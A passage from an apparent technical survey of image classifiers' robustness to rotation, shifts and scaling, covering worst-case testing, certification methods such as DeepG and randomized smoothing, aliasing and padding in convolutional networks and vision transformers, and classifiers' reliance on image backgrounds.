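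An image that is misclassified at 1% of transformations has a 90% chance of passing ten random draws. That chance falls to 60% at a failure rate of 5%, and to 11% at 20%. Ten draws therefore catch most of the very fragile images, but the full grid also catches images that rarely fail, which probably account for most of the 16-point difference between the two methods on ImageNet. Engstrom and colleagues counted the failing grid points for each image and found that most images had only a few, but a significant fraction failed at 20% of the grid or more.

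### What the grid leaves out

Adding points to a grid can only lower the accuracy or leave it unchanged, because an image that failed at an old point still fails, and one that passed them all may fail at a new one. A new grid that dropped some old points could, by luck, give a slightly higher figure. The 31.42% for ImageNet is therefore an upper limit, and the true figure could be a good deal lower. The grid's shifts are 12 pixels apart, so it contains 25 of the 2,401 whole-pixel shifts in the range, or about 1%. For CIFAR-10, adding points would make little difference because the accuracy is already down to 2.80%.

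A program can search more finely where a failure still seems possible, rather than using a uniform grid. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023) tests large ImageNet networks this way under combined rotation, scaling and translation. The search relies on limits on how fast the network's output can change as the transformation parameters change.

### What a worst case over 30 degrees means in ordinary use

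The grid figure is a poor forecast of everyday accuracy because people seldom tilt a camera by 30°, and nobody picks the most damaging tilt for each photograph. Even the random figure is pessimistic for most uses, because it treats a 28° tilt as being as likely as a 2° tilt. The worst case also depends heavily on the size of the range tested. In Shifman and Weiss's test, the worst one-pixel shift changed ResNet50's predicted label on only 13.6% of images.

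The worst case matters when a system sees the same object many times and one mistake is enough to cause trouble. If a camera recorded ten frames of each object at random tilts and positions within this range, the ImageNet network would label all ten correctly for about 48% of objects, which is its worst-of-10 accuracy. An alarm that goes off at the first wrong label would therefore fail for about 52% of objects, even though the network labels 63% of single frames correctly.

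For an attacker who can turn a picture before uploading it, ten tries are enough for many images.

### The smallest transformation that changes the label

A tester can also turn the search around and, instead of fixing a range, look for the smallest transformation that changes the label of each image. If $r(x)$ is its size for image $x$, then the worst-case prediction agreement for all transformations up to size $t$ is

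$$G_{\text{worst}}(t) = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{i : r(x_i) > t\}$$

where # means "the number of". One search per image therefore gives the whole worst-case curve, and the tester doesn't have to choose a limit such as 30° in advance.

Fawzi and Frossard's *Manitest* works this way, measuring a transformation's size by path length. *Geometric robustness of deep networks* does the same using a faster, gradient-based method called ManiFool. Engstrom and colleagues doubt how close ManiFool comes to the true minimum, because gradient-based search did poorly in their tests. If the search misses a smaller transformation, $r(x)$ comes out too large and the model looks more robust than it is.

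Path lengths are also hard to interpret. An engineer can compare a rotation of 4 degrees with the way a camera is mounted, but can't do the same with a path length of 1.7. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) similarly object that ManiFool's scores are difficult to compare with the usual robustness specifications. One remedy is to measure size in degrees alone or pixels alone, and accept a separate curve for each transformation.

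### Proving that no angle in a range changes the label

Searching over rotation angles cannot rule out a failure between the angles tested. The same problem applies to scaling, so a proof for either has to cover infinitely many images. A program can check every whole-pixel translation because there are finitely many of them.

Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced a method called DeepG that does this in five steps:

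1. Split the range of angles into short intervals.
2. For each pixel, compute its value at a few angles in the interval. Fit one straight line below these values and another above them, as tightly as possible.
3. Work out how far the pixel's value could cross each line between the sampled angles, and move the line outwards by that amount. The value now stays between the two lines at every angle.
4. Pass the lines to a verifier, a program that computes limits for every number in the network, layer by layer, up to the class scores.
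5. Check whether the lowest possible score of the true class is above the highest possible score of every other class. If this holds for all the intervals, the image is certified.

Balunović and colleagues illustrate the second and third steps with one pixel of an MNIST digit rotated by 0 to 0.785 radians (45°). At angles of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians, the pixel has the values 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. The best line below these points is $1.07 - 0.90\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the angle. At an angle of zero, the line gives 1.07, above the largest possible pixel value, so it isn't a lower limit at every angle. The program calculates that the line is too high by at most 0.08, with a tolerance of 0.02, so it lowers the line by 0.10 to $0.97 - 0.90\varphi$.

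The program finds that 0.08 without checking every angle by using a Lipschitz constant $L$, which limits how fast a quantity can change with the angle. No angle in an interval of width $w$ is more than $w/2$ from the midpoint, so the quantity is at most its midpoint value plus $Lw/2$. The program keeps halving the interval with the highest upper bound until that bound is within the tolerance.

An older method, interval bounds, gives each pixel a fixed minimum and maximum for the whole range of angles. The verifier must then cover images that no rotation produces, such as one that combines a pixel's value at 0° with its neighbour's value at 30°. DeepG's sloping lines bound each pixel's value according to the angle, which is the same for every pixel, and so exclude most of these impossible images. For MNIST rotations of up to 30°, DeepG certified 87.8% of the digits that the network labelled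 correctly, compared with 7.1% for interval bounds.

If the check in the last step fails, the image may still be robust, because the lines also enclose some images that no rotation can produce. Balunović and colleagues also tested 100 random transformations of each image, which shows how many cases remained undecided. All figures are percentages of the images that the network labelled correctly.

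| Transformation | Failure found | Certified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation up to 30° | 0.0 | 87.8 | 12.2 |
| MNIST, translation up to 2 pixels each way | 1.0 | 77.0 | 22.0 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | 10.8 | 87.8 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 2° with shearing up to 2% | 5.6 | 54.2 | 40.2 |

These networks were small, and the researchers had trained them with the relevant transformations and with damaging pixel noise. For the MNIST translations, DeepG certified 77% of digits for a network trained this way, but only 12% for the same network with ordinary training.

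### Guarantees from random votes

Verifiers become slow and imprecise on large networks. Randomized smoothing avoids this by treating the network as a black box. It makes many randomly perturbed copies of the image, runs the network on each one, and returns the most common label.

Suppose the random perturbations are translations, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ pixels. If somebody first shifts the image, the copies are spread around a slightly different centre, but most of the two spreads overlap. The vote can therefore change only by a limited amount. If the top label wins at least a share $p_A$ of the copies and the runner-up at most $p_B$, the result is the same for every shift shorter than

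$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma = 10$ pixels, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, $R$ is 12.8 pixels.

The argument requires that two small transformations in a row equal one larger one. This holds for whole-pixel translations with mirrored borders but fails for rotation, because rotating an image by 15° twice blurs it more than rotating it by 30° once. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, identified this obstacle and proposed three defences. One has only a heuristic guarantee, one has a guarantee for images drawn from a distribution, and one has a guarantee for the individual image.

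*TSS* handles rotation by combining a fine grid with random pixel noise. The program rotates the image to a series of closely spaced angles $\alpha_i$ and takes a vote over noisy copies at each. The formula above then gives a radius $R$, now measured as a distance between pixel values, within which the vote cannot change. Next, the program computes an upper limit for the largest gap between any rotated image and its nearest neighbour on the grid:

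$$M = \max_{\alpha}\,\min_i\,\lVert \phi(x,\alpha) - \phi(x,\alpha_i)\rVert_2$$

Here $\phi(x,\alpha)$ is the image $x$ rotated by $\alpha$. If $M$ is smaller than $R$ and the vote gives the same label at every grid angle, the label is the same over the whole range of angles. Pixel distance works for this because rotating an image by neighbouring angles produces nearly identical images.

This takes a lot of computation. For CIFAR-10, the grid has 556 angles with up to 10,000 noisy copies at each, so one image can require up to 5.6 million network runs, although the program stops early when the outcome is clear.

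For CIFAR-10, *TSS* reports a certified accuracy of 70.6% for rotations of up to 10° and 63.6% for up to 30°. Fischer and colleagues' method reached 37% and 22% in the same comparison. On MNIST, *TSS* reports 97.4% for rotations of up to 50°. The table gives the results for ImageNet and the accuracy that remained when the researchers searched for damaging transformations.

| ImageNet transformation | Certified | Smoothed model, after search | Ordinary model, after search |
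|---|---|---|---|
| Translation up to 100 pixels | 50.0 | 69.2 | 46.2 |
| Rotation up to 30° | 30.4 | 37.8 | 37.0 |
| Scaling by up to 30% | 26.4 | 36.4 | 49.8 |

The smoothed model's true worst-case accuracy under rotation is between 30.4% and 37.8%, apart from a sampling error of about 4 points for the 500 images tested. Against these searches, the ordinary model did about as well under rotation and clearly better under scaling. Adding noise to every image makes it harder to recognise, so on ImageNet obtaining the guarantee lowers accuracy and brings little or no visible gain against rotation and scaling. The guarantee does give the user a minimum accuracy that a better search cannot lower.

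DeepG's certificate is deterministic and applies to the unmodified network. The *TSS* certificate applies only to the voting system, and allows a 0.1% chance of error because it estimates the vote from a sample. It also requires a black mask outside the central circle of the image. Both certificates assume bilinear interpolation and cover one image at a time, so a new photograph needs its own proof. A certified accuracy of 65% means that the proof succeeded for 65% of the test images.

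### Results since 2025

The newest results for rotation come from a faster version of DeepG by Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (*Certified geometric robustness*, 2026). They noticed that the best line in the second step must touch at least one sampled point, so a program can compute all the candidate lines directly and pick the best, without a general-purpose solver. They also replaced repeated halving of intervals with a fixed division into equal parts, so a graphics processor can handle all pixels at once.

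| Dataset and rotation | Accuracy, unaltered | Certified accuracy | DeepG, seconds per image | New method, seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, up to 30° | 98% | 98% | 211 | 0.40 |
| CIFAR-10, up to 10° | 74% | 65% | 2,390 | 1.90 |

DeepG reached the same certified accuracies in this comparison, so the gain is in speed. Some of that gain comes from the hardware, because DeepG can't use a graphics processor. For CIFAR-10, 65 of the 74 correctly labelled images were certified, or 87.8%, the same share Balunović and colleagues reported in 2019.

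Speed matters because a faster method can divide the range into smaller intervals. With intervals of 6°, the new method certified 86% of the MNIST digits, and with intervals of 1° it certified all 98% that the network labelled correctly. The additional 12% were also robust, but the limits for 6° intervals were too loose to prove it. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) instead tightens the limits by using several connected line segments for each pixel. This raised the certified share to 91% with 6° intervals, but took longer.

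Even interval bounds can work if the range of transformations is divided very finely and the network is trained for them. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022) describes such a method. Cohen and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-10 with intervals of 0.0002°, or 100,000 intervals for rotations of up to 10°. It certified 63.2% of 10,000 images, taking about one second per image. On the network from the DeepG experiments, which had no such training, it never certified more than 23%.

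Larger images remain difficult to certify. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with small images, Cohen and colleagues certified 18% of 100 images for rotations of up to 5°, using a network with no special geometric training. *GSmooth* (2022) had described the performance of such proofs on realistic datasets as unsatisfactory, and this result doesn't change that assessment much. For full-size ImageNet, the 30.4% from *TSS* still appears to be the highest published figure for rotations of up to 30°.

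Durand and colleagues extended the proofs from flat rotations to camera movements. When a camera turns left or right, the perspective of a flat object such as a road sign changes in a way that no combination of rotation, scaling and translation reproduces exactly. The table shows the share of 100 MNIST digits that they could certify as the range of such turns grew.

| Turn of the camera, up to | 1° | 2° | 3° | 4° | 5° | 10° |
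|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 76% | 68% | 57% | 41% | 25% | 0% |

Limits on pixel values get looser as the range of angles widens, so the zero at 10° doesn't mean that every digit fails somewhere in that range. Durand and colleagues say the usual remedy is to split the range into smaller intervals. Doing this raised Cohen and colleagues' result from 86% to 98%.

Another classifier in the same tests tells pilots whether a runway is visible. Its developers had trained it without any robustness objective. The proof succeeded for 16% of test images when the camera moved by up to 10 centimetres, and for 1% when it rotated by up to 1°. For the other 99%, telling real failures from cases the method could not decide would require a search over the same range.

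## Why does a network built from convolutions react to a shift?

A convolutional layer is equivariant to shifts, meaning that its output, called a feature map, moves with the image. The ReLU, a common step that replaces negative values with zero, acts on each value separately, so it preserves equivariance. Averaging each feature map over all positions then gives invariance. A network made only of these operations would give the same output after any shift, as long as nothing entered or left the frame.

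Azulay and Weiss trained such a network on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was about 80%, similar to that of a comparable ordinary network, and its predictions never changed under shifts, even for pictures shrunk to sizes not in its training data. Ordinary networks differ only in that they discard positions between layers, a step called subsampling. Keeping every second row and column leaves a quarter of the values, which saves a lot of computation.

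### Max-pooling and a shift of one position

Max-pooling is a common form of subsampling. In the simplest case, it divides a row of values into pairs and keeps the larger value in each. Zhang applied it to a row of eight values and to the same row shifted cyclically by one place.

| | Original row | Shifted row |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 |
| After max-pooling | 0 1 0 1 | 1 1 1 1 |
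| Total after pooling | 2 | 4 |

Both inputs contain the same blocks of ones, but the shift doubles the total of the pooled output. Max-pooling can be split into two operations, and the second causes the whole change. The first takes the larger of each value and its right-hand neighbour at every position, which turns the original row into 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1. When the input shifts, this row shifts with it. The second operation discards every other value. Keeping the values in odd-numbered places gives 0 1 0 1, while keeping those in even-numbered places gives 1 1 1 1. Shifting the input by one place switches between these two sets.

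Zhang's remedy is to blur the row before discarding any values. If each value becomes a weighted average of itself (weight ½) and its two neighbours (weight ¼ each), the two possible results are 0.5 1 0.5 1 and 0.75 0.75 0.75 0.75. They still differ at every position, but both add up to 3, so the average over all positions is the same.

### The sampling theorem

The blur works because samples determine a signal completely only if the sampling rate is at least twice the signal's highest frequency. Keeping every second position gives half a sample per pixel, so the highest safe frequency is a quarter of a cycle per pixel, or a pattern that repeats every four pixels.

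The row 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 is the sum of its average, 0.75, and a component that alternates between −0.25 and +0.25 from one pixel to the next. This component is −0.25 in the odd-numbered places, so the samples there average 0.5. It is +0.25 in the even-numbered places, so the samples there average 1. With four samples each, these averages give the totals of 2 and 4 in the table. Sampling has turned the alternating pattern into a change in the average, which is an example of aliasing. Zhang's blur removes the alternating component.

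Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) show in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* that when an image moves, coarse patterns produced by aliasing can move the wrong distance or even in the opposite direction, much as wheels in a film can seem to turn backwards.

Azulay and Weiss call a feature map $r$ "shiftable" if the values at the kept positions $x_i$ are enough to reconstruct it everywhere:

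$$r(x) = \sum_i B(x - x_i)\, r(x_i)$$

Here $B$ is a fixed interpolation function. By the sampling theorem, this is possible if the map contains no frequencies above the limit. They then prove that the total over the kept positions doesn't change when the image shifts:

$$\sum_x r(x) = \sum_x \sum_i r(x_i)\,B(x - x_i) = \sum_i r(x_i) \sum_x B(x - x_i) = K \sum_i r(x_i)$$

The proof substitutes the definition and swaps the order of the sums. The inner sum has the same value $K$ for every sample, because each sample uses the same function $B$, centred at a different position. The total over the kept positions is therefore the total over all positions divided by $K$. A shift doesn't change the total over all positions, so it can't change the total over the kept positions either, although individual samples may change.

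If a layer's ear detector responds only when an ear is exactly at the centre of its filter, an image with one ear produces a feature map with a single sharp peak of height 1. Subsampling keeps or discards this peak depending on the shift, so the sampled values add up to either 1 or 0. If the detector also responds more weakly to ears slightly off-centre, the peak is broader, and the sampled values can add up to the same total wherever the peak lies.

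### Which shifts are safe

If a feature map isn't shiftable, the output is guaranteed to stay the same only when the shift moves every kept position onto another kept position. With one layer that keeps every second position, the shift must be a multiple of two pixels, and each further layer of this kind doubles that number.

Zhang confirmed this pattern with cyclic shifts in a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10. The feature maps moved exactly with the image until the first subsampling step, and equivariance deteriorated at each later one. The five steps give a total subsampling factor of 32, the full width of a CIFAR-10 image, so only a shift that returns the image to its starting position is guaranteed to leave the output unchanged. In the 134-layer InceptionResNetV2, the total factor is 60 in each direction, and Azulay and Weiss expect exact invariance for only one in 60², or 3,600, shifts,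 which never includes a one-pixel shift.

### Why blurring first is not enough

If a network were linear, developers could prevent aliasing by blurring its input images enough. A ReLU makes this impossible because it can create new high frequencies after the blur. Azulay and Weiss show this with a single peak, a shifted copy of it, and a blur with weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1.

| | Input | After the blur | Every second value kept | 5 subtracted, then ReLU |
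|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original peak | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 1 4 6 4 1 0 | 0 4 4 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
| Total for the original | 1 | 16 | 8 | 0 |
| Shifted peak | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 4 6 4 1 0 0 | 1 6 1 0 | 0 1 0 0 |
| Total for the shifted copy | 1 | 16 | 8 | 1 |

(They print the last non-zero value as 6, but 6 minus 5 is 1. The totals differ either way.)

The blur and the subsampling preserve the total, consistent with the theorem. But one version spreads it over two moderate values and the other concentrates it in one high value, and only the high value passes the threshold of 5. The same problem occurs even with a perfect blur filter, where one version has a single sample of 1, the other has two of about 0.64, and any threshold between these values keeps the first version and removes the second. Whether a network is shiftable therefore depends on its learned thresholds and weights as well as its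 design.

A ReLU cuts off a smooth wave at zero, leaving a sharp corner that contains arbitrarily high frequencies, but squaring a wave at most doubles its frequency. For this reason, *Alias-Free Convnets* (2023), which introduced the AFC network mentioned above, replaces the usual nonlinear steps with polynomials.

### Sensitivity grows with depth

If subsampling and nonlinear steps are responsible, the later layers of a network should be more sensitive to shifts than the early ones. Azulay and Weiss tested this by training a separate classifier on the output of intermediate layers in three networks. With early layers, a one-pixel crop shift changed the predicted label less than 5% of the time, and the rate rose with depth. The rate was low for early layers even though classifiers based on them are probably less accurate, which would normally make them change labels more often.

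In individual feature maps from the last layers of VGG16, a moving object produced a blurred patch of response whose total stayed roughly constant. ResNet50 and InceptionResNetV2 had sharper responses, which appeared when the object was at one position and vanished when it was at another.

Gruver and colleagues measured how much each layer contributes. Their method transforms the input of a function $f$ by a tiny amount $t$, undoes the transformation on the output, and computes how fast the result changes:

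$$\mathcal{L}f(x) = \frac{d}{dt}\Big|_{t=0} T_{-t}\, f(T_t\, x)$$

This "Lie derivative" is zero for a perfectly equivariant function. For a whole network, it is the sum of the layers' errors, each scaled by how much later layers amplify or dampen it. In pretrained convolutional networks, much of the error came from subsampling and nonlinear steps such as the ReLU. The method uses shifts far smaller than a pixel, so it also counts errors that disappear when the image moves by a whole pixel.

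### How zero padding reveals position

Besides aliasing, the image border can also make a convolutional network react to a shift. Near the border, a filter extends beyond the image, and most networks fill the missing area with zeros. A filter that copies the value on its right, for example, moves the whole picture one place to the left, so an object at the left edge disappears from the feature map while an object at the right edge remains. The highest value in the map then depends on where the object was.

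Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, trained a network with a single 5-by-5 filter to tell whether an identical patch was in the top-left or bottom-right corner of an image. The network was always right, whereas a translation-invariant network could only guess. In a similar test with larger networks, ResNet-18 could still distinguish the two locations when a black border put them 128 pixels from the edge of the image. Every pixel in an ordinary 224-pixel input is within 112 pixels of an edge, so such a network can in principle use position anywhere in the image.

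To test whether networks use position when the task doesn't require it, they trained small networks to decide whether a red block was to the left or right of a green one. In the training images, one class always appeared near the top and the other near the bottom. The table gives accuracy in per cent on test images with the same arrangement and with the two positions swapped.

| Border handling | Same arrangement | Swapped |
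|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0 | 0.2 |
| Zero padding | 99.8 | 8.4 |
| Wrap-around padding | 73.7 | 73.7 |
| Wider zero padding that keeps every response | 89.7 | 89.7 |

With ordinary zero padding, the network had mostly learned the position instead of the order of the colours. Wider padding prevents this because the filter then applies every weight to every part of the image.

Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, looked for position information in networks already trained on ImageNet. They left the networks unchanged and trained one small convolutional layer to turn their feature maps into an image that brightens steadily from one side to the other. On photographs, the layer's output had a correlation with the correct pattern of 0.74 for VGG16 and 0.93 for ResNet-152, but only 0.01 when the layer worked directly on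 the pixels. On a black image, the correlation was 0.99 for ResNet-152. Such an image has no content, so the position information must come from how the network treats the borders.

Removing the padding from VGG16 lowered the correlation on photographs from 0.74 to 0.38. This is imperfect evidence, since removing padding from a trained network also disturbs its other computations. In a follow-up, *Position, Padding and Predictions*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) conclude that a network without padding can't encode position at all. This seems to contradict the colour experiment, in which the network without padding relied on position most. The results probably differ because the two teams tested different abilities. Without padding, a network has nothing to compute coordinates from in a blank image, but its filters can still miss an object close to one particular edge.

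Averaging over positions at the end of the network doesn't remove information about where an object is. The network computes many feature maps, or channels, and averages each one separately. If one channel responds only to objects near the top of the image, its average still depends on the object's position. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) identifies this encoding by channel as the way position information survives the averaging.

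### Patches and position codes in vision transformers

A vision transformer, the design behind DINOv2, cuts the image into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and converts each into a list of numbers called a token. *Vanilla Group Equivariant Vision Transformer* (2026) explains that this is usually done with a convolution that moves one patch width at a time. With 16-pixel patches, it therefore computes a result at only one in 256 positions. A one-pixel shift moves one column of pixels out of every patch and another column in. Only shifts by multiples of 16 pixels reproduce the same patches, and even then the tokens differ, because the network adds a code to each one based on its position in the grid.

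*Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers* (2023) says that the patches and position codes break equivariance, and that normalisation and other layers that process tokens one by one are harmless. Gruver and colleagues also found that the patches were the largest source of error, but the remaining error was spread evenly over the nonlinear layers, including normalisation. Both findings can be right, because layers that treat all tokens alike handle a shift by a whole patch correctly, but nonlinear layers can add aliasing when the shift is one pixel, which is only a sixteenth of a patch.

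The effect is visible in DINOv2, whose probabilities swing from one crop to the next. Shifman and Weiss attribute these swings to the model's use of non-overlapping patches, but they show the pattern for only a few example images.

Ercan (2026), in *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers*, estimated how much sensitivity to the patch grid's position reduces performance on tasks other than classification. The method runs the same network with the grid at four different offsets, aligns the outputs and averages them. When DINOv3 labelled the pixels of street scenes, averaging raised the overlap with the correct regions from 52.90% to 53.53%. Averaging over ordinary whole-pixel shifts reached 53.22%, so about half of the small gain didn't require the specially chosen offsets. For matching points between pictures, the gain was 0.96 points with DINOv3 and 3.75 with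 DINOv2.

Position codes may contribute less to shift sensitivity than patches do. *What DINO saw* attributes DINOv2's good results under cyclic shifts to the classifiers trained on its representations, which had apparently learned to ignore most of the position information. Training can also compensate for a design that isn't equivariant. Gruver and colleagues compared hundreds of trained models and found that transformers were often more equivariant than convolutional networks, and that larger and more accurate models of either kind tended to have smaller equivariance errors.

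### Why rotation and scaling are different

A convolution slides its filter across the image but never turns or resizes it. If a filter that measures the change in brightness from left to right gives a response of 1 to a vertical edge, it gives $\cos\theta$ to the same edge turned by an angle $\theta$. This is 0.996 at 5°, 0.87 at 30° and 0 at 90°. Turning the edge from 45° to 50° lowers the response by 9%. Averaging over positions can't undo this, because the response values themselves have changed.

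A network can learn different filters for different orientations. Rotating the image then moves the response from one channel to another, and the final average is computed separately for each channel. The design doesn't make the two channels equivalent, so the network has to learn from examples that they represent the same object.

Scaling also changes the size of features, so a filter that matches an eye ten pixels wide matches one nine pixels wide less well. Even if the feature map shrank by exactly the same factor as the image, its average would change. An object scaled by 0.9 covers only 81% of its former area, so a response spread over the object would lose 19% of its total.

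A small rotation still acts partly as a shift. When a 224-pixel image turns by 5°, an ear near the edge turns by only 5° but moves about ten pixels, so aliasing affects it too. Gruver and colleagues found that each layer of a ResNet-50 contributed almost the same share of the error for rotation and scaling as for translation, and took this as evidence that aliasing is the main source of all three errors. However, the shares can match even when the total errors differ. Their measure also describes only infinitely small rotations, at which the response to the vertical edge above doesn't change at all, so it can't show what happens at 30°.

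### How much does aliasing explain?

Aliasing changes a network's scores, but the label flips only if the change exceeds the margin between the top two scores, so the same network can be stable on one image and unstable on another. Azulay and Weiss compared each test image with the most similar images in the training set. Shifting the crop by one pixel almost never changed the label of images that closely resembled training images, but it did for nearly 30% of the least similar ones. One network's confidence in its label also helped predict whether other networks would flip on the same image, though less well than similarity did. The subsampling was the same for every image, so aliasing alone can't explain which labels change.

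It could still cause most of the disturbance. We can estimate how much it causes from Shifman and Weiss's measurements, because AFC is a modified ConvNeXt-T. The table shows the percentage of labels that changed under random crop shifts.

| Network | 1 pixel | 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 3.90 | 7.21 |
| AFC | 0.95 | 3.43 |

The redesign removed about three quarters of the flips for one-pixel shifts and half for nine-pixel shifts. The remaining flips come from pixels entering and leaving at the border, since AFC is exactly stable when those pixels wrap around instead. That stability also means AFC can't use zero padding to locate objects, so the three quarters include the effect of padding as well as aliasing. The networks also differ in accuracy and training, so this estimate is rough. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) found similar evidence for transformers, with its redesigned network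 more robust to crop shifts than the original and several other transformers.

Kayhan and van Gemert's results help to separate the effects of padding and aliasing. They trained ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet classes and compared its labels for each image at two random diagonal shifts of up to 64 pixels. The labels disagreed for 9.8% of pairs. Wider padding reduced this to 8.6%, blurring before subsampling to 8.3%, and both together to 7.3%. The two effects seem similar in size and largely independent. However, blurring does not remove the aliasing that a later ReLU creates, so the reduction from blurring understates the role of aliasing.

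A network could in principle avoid aliasing without a redesign by learning filters that respond only to smooth patterns. Azulay and Weiss point out that training on random crops doesn't force it to learn such filters, because a network can reach zero training error with predictions that are stable only for the training images.

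## What do the failures show about background, position and pose?

If training on random crops makes predictions stable only for pictures like the training images, its benefit depends on how those images show their objects. When nearly all of them show a dog near the centre and at one typical size, predictions for a small dog in the corner may be very unstable even after this training.

### Photographer's bias

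Photographer's bias is the tendency of dataset photographs to show objects centred, upright and at a typical size. To look for it in ImageNet, Azulay and Weiss marked the eyes by hand in the pictures of Tibetan terriers, because the position of the eyes indicates where the dog is and the distance between them indicates how large it appears. Almost all the pictures were centred close-ups of the face. After a statistical test across all ImageNet categories, they called the dataset extremely biased in the positions and sizes of its objects.

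If this bias limits what a network learns, labels should flip more often on pictures that depart from it. To measure how typical a test image is, Azulay and Weiss correlated the list of numbers ResNet50 computes for it just before classification with the same list for every training image, then averaged the ten highest correlations. Close-ups of a dog scored high, and pictures of a dog at a distance among other objects scored low. The flip rates already described rise from near zero to about 30% as typicality falls, and the three networks they tested gave similar curves.

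This is good evidence that prediction flips concentrate in unfamiliar pictures, but weaker evidence that position and size make those pictures unfamiliar. A photograph of a dog, a sofa and a lamp has three defensible labels, so the classifier's top scores may be close together regardless of the dog's size.

The black-frame test was also repeated with photographs of different sizes. When the photograph was about 220 pixels wide, nearly the full frame, shifting or resizing it by one pixel changed the label about 10% of the time, compared with roughly 30% at 100 pixels for the newer networks. But a smaller photograph also has less detail and more black around it, and one pixel is a larger fraction of its width, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the object's size.

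### Three causes of a falling curve

Apart from blur and aliasing, a fall in accuracy or agreement during a sweep has at least three possible causes:

- The object's position, size or pose is unfamiliar to the network.
- The network relied on the background, and the useful part of it has left the frame or moved.
- The border is artificial, like the black corners of a rotated image.

A sweep that transforms whole images can't separate the effects of background, position and pose, because the object and its background move together. For example, shrinking a photograph inside a black frame shrinks both the object and the background, and also adds a border.

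When a rotated view is cropped from a larger image, a 5° rotation replaces only 4% of the frame, so lost background is unlikely to explain many of the changed predictions. Enlarging an image by a factor of 1.5 makes an object that filled 35.8% of the frame, the ImageNet average, fill about 80%, and shrinks the background from 64% of the frame to 20%. If accuracy falls, the cause may be the lost background or the larger object.

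To separate the causes, a tester has to change one thing and keep the others fixed.

| Test | Object | Background | Possible side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep over whole images | moves | moves with it | artificial border |
| Background swap | stays the same | changes | visible cut around the object |
| Rendered object on a plain background | moves | contains no cues | looks less like a photograph |
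| Moving only the object | moves | stays the same | visible cut and a filled-in hole |

### Swapping the background

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) built a set of test images called ImageNet-9 by grouping ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, insect and vehicle. They cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs. In one version, the new background came from a photograph of the same class, so an insect might move from one leaf to another. In a second version, it came from a photograph of a random class.

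Pasting leaves visible edges and sometimes cuts off part of the object, and these flaws alone can cause errors. Both versions have them, so the difference in accuracy between the versions measures reliance on the background. The table gives accuracies in per cent for the two networks trained on ImageNet with the largest and smallest differences.

| Images | Largest difference | Smallest difference |
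|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 91.0 | 96.2 |
| New background, same class | 69.7 | 82.3 |
| New background, random class | 56.1 | 76.3 |
| Difference between the last two versions | 13.6 | 6.0 |

The second network's accuracy fell by 19.9 points from the original photographs to the random backgrounds, but only 6.0 of those points came from changing the background's class. Without the same-class control, the comparison would have overstated the network's reliance on background more than threefold.

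Networks trained only on the nine broad classes relied on the background more, with differences of 13 to 22 points. Xiao and colleagues found that neither the size of the training set nor the number of classes explained much of this. They also trained networks on backgrounds alone, and these classified 40 to 50% of the test images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing.

The worst case is far more severe than the average. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made the classifier name the background's class instead of the object's. A single insect background caused the same error for as many as 52% of non-insect objects. As with worst-case rotations, these figures don't predict how often an ordinary change of scene causes an error.

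Newer models still depend on the background. *How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) tested 35 models, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and CLIP. The researchers removed the object from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, filled the hole and inserted objects from other classes. They ranked classes by their difference from the removed object's class, using the weights that ten trained classifiers assign to each class. A background that held a bird therefore counts as a close match for another kind of bird and a distant match for a television.

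Accuracy fell for every model as the mismatch grew, by 9 to 19 percentage points between the closest and the most distant matches. It still fell after Bersch and colleagues accounted for the object's size and placement and the visibility of the cut edge. Accuracy was about 12 to 16 points lower for objects on a black, white or noisy background than for the original photographs. With the object removed, six representative models still predicted its class 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes.

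However, the steady decline depends on the measure of mismatch. Distances based on word meanings or on the WordNet hierarchy gave differently shaped curves. For a minority of backgrounds, mostly scenes with human surroundings, recognition became easier as the mismatch grew. The result is better read as a finding about classes that look alike to classifiers than as a general law about objects in strange places.

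Bersch and colleagues also examined which class each image patch pointed to in one vision transformer, ViT-B/16. In some errors, many patches pointed to the correct object but the final label was still wrong. A method that used the patches to re-rank the labels raised accuracy by 5.7 points, though only on the images used to develop it. But in most of the extra errors at large mismatch, few patches showed any sign of the object.

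### When the background is a fair clue

Using the background isn't always a mistake. People do it too, as Xiao and colleagues point out, and it may be the only way to identify a blurred or distorted object. Suppose a distant white animal is either a polar bear or a dog. If the animal's appearance $o$ and the background $b$ are independent within each class, the odds are

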